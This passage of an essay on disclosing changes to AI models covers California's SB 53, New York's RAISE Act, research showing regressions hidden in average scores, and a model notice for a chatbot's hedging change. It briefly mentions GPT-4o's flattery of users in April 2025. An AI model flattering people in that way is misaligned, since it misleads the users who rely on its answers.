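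Even if a company decided that a value shift, such as a new position on rent control, was a substantial modification, its report could meet every requirement without mentioning the shift. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

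The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions an earlier state law that applies to each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system or service. The earlier law covers systems as well as models, but it requires companies to document their training data, which a prompt edit doesn't change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act requires a transparency report, which the original did not. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this requirement mirrors California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that developers' frameworks must also address when they have modified a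 model enough to require disclosure. Both states would therefore treat the rent-control edit in much the same way, and whether it had to be disclosed would depend largely on the developer's own criteria.

The RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A travel company that rewrote the prompt of an assistant built on someone else's model would have no duty under the act to report the change.

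New York may eventually set a clearer threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could perhaps use them to define a substantial modification. California's law provides for annual recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not of a substantial modification.

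### Why an average result is not enough

In February 2022, Microsoft described an update to its image-recognition service as "general performance and AI quality improvements". *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of a notice that gives customers almost no information. The paper proposes that providers publish a "ChangeList", a searchable report showing the kinds of input on which a model has improved or become worse.

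To show what such a report could reveal, they compared old and new versions of six commercial services, three that label images and three language models. Google's image service became slightly more accurate overall between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Its accuracy at tagging people fell by 40.9 points for people playing baseball and by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs. A newspaper that used the service to search its archive could have adopted the update for its better average accuracy and then found fewer of its old pictures.

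A fall like this can go unnoticed in an average score. If black-and-white photographs made up 2 per cent of a test set, a 17.7-point fall on them would lower the overall score by only about 0.35 points, and a small improvement on the other pictures would more than offset that.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found 63 cases across the three image services where performance on a particular kind of picture had worsened significantly. According to the abstract, all 63 came from updates that improved performance overall, but the count appears to include cases from EveryPixel, a service whose average performance fell slightly.

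The language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-3's average score on 4,470 questions rose after an update. Its answers improved on 21.2 per cent of the questions but got worse on 14 per cent. It did much better on geography and slightly worse on basketball, though the basketball result could be due to chance because it was based on only 57 questions.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who worked on or with such services. All five who worked for providers said they usually notified customers of updates, but customers complained that the notices were vague. One developer hadn't received an email about an update. Customers could run their own tests, but one engineer said this would be expensive to repeat after every update, and the developer who had missed the email had no test set for their project. All eight said a detailed list of changes could persuade them not to adopt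 an update, although some doubted providers would keep the old version running.

### What a useful notice contains

Newsrooms usually publish corrections only for errors, but a notice about a model should also cover changes that nobody considers a mistake. The table shows what the company in the rent-control example might publish, with all details invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 3 March, 14:00 UTC; prompt version 18 replaces version 17; model snapshot unchanged |
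| Layer | System prompt, with the old and new wording; no change to the weights, classifiers or routing |
| Affected products | Website and mobile apps on all plans; API not affected |
| Reason | Users complained that the chatbot sounded too certain about disputed policies |
| Expected direction | More hedging on policy questions; no intended change in which side the chatbot favours |
| Results before and after | Heavily hedged answers to 400 policy questions rose from 20% to 45% overall, and from 15% to 70% on rent control; refusals stayed at 2% |
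| Noise | Two runs of the old version differed by up to 2 percentage points |
| Known limitations | Tested only in English and only on the first answer in a conversation |
| Keeping the old version | Not possible in the apps; developers can send prompt version 17 with the same snapshot through the API |

The date and version let people work out which answers came from which system, as the stricter definition of a silent update requires. A researcher can use the layer that changed to decide what to test. For example, if only the prompt has changed, replaying the old prompt on the same snapshot should restore the old behaviour.

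The results by topic are useful for the same reason as the ChangeList. Customers could not tell from the overall figure of 45 per cent that answers about rent control had changed much more than most. But a list of topics will never be complete. For the three image services, the kinds of picture that Eyuboglu and colleagues identified explained only 5 to 17 per cent of the variation in how the updates affected individual images. Access to the old version therefore matters, because customers can use it to check cases that the provider didn't think to test.

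Mohanty and colleagues suggest describing the practical effects of an update rather than making abstract claims such as "better accuracy". They also say people might favour a model merely because the company calls it new, even when it performs worse. The rent-control notice avoids words like "improved" for this reason, and because some users will prefer the firmer answers.

Most people will never read a table like this, so Ferrario and Hatherley recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. Their example is a tool that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the tool on newer cases. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Doctors would see a short banner with the date and the warning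 "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." They could tap it for a summary, and auditors could read the full record.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want recipients to acknowledge important notices. They imagine a doctor who, four days after the update, wrongly keeps a patient under observation instead of arranging a transfer. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool was introduced. But neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. A recorded acknowledgement would provide some evidence of this, although someone can dismiss a banner without understanding it.

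For a change in a chatbot's hedging, the company could show each user a single line, with a link to the full notice, the first time they ask a policy question after the edit. Requiring every user to acknowledge the change would be excessive.

### Objections to disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that people would stop reading notices if they received too many. A company can avoid this by logging every change on a public page but sending alerts only about those that cross a threshold and affect the recipient. The log need not be overwhelming, since the 143 updates in the OECD article amount to fewer than two a month for each developer. Including changes that currently go undocumented would increase that number, perhaps considerably, but researchers could still search a long log by date or product. The company would also have to record why it judged a change too small for an alert, so that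 auditors could review the decision.

Companies also cannot announce effects they haven't foreseen, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But if a company immediately publishes the date, the component it changed and what it tested, users who notice something odd can at least check whether the change might explain it. The company can add other effects as it discovers them, dating each addition so that readers can see what it knew at release.

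Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding how a company made a change than for withholding what the change did. A notice can report that hedging rose from 20 to 45 per cent without revealing the training data or the reward signals. Likewise, if a safeguard might be easier to evade once users can see it, a company can disclose which requests are affected without explaining how it detects them. SB 53 offers a model for information that must stay secret. Developers may redact trade secrets from their published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The company still decides what to redact, so someone independent would need to see the full text to check that the redactions were justified.

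The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure would slow down urgent fixes. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late at night to reduce the flattery, waiting for full test results would have prolonged the problem. But OpenAI could have published a short notice with the date and the new wording without much delay, then added the results a few days later. Companies can also prepare for routine changes. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning, under which manufacturers specify in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will control them.

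Full re-evaluation takes longer than publishing a notice, and Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger could require it even for an urgent safety fix. If a company found its model giving dangerous advice and quickly trained it to refuse, refusals might change enough to set off the trigger. A sensible rule would let the company deploy the fix first and complete the evaluation by a fixed deadline. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist such rules anyway, because they would raise costs, bring more scrutiny from auditors and remove some of the flexibility that silent updates give them.
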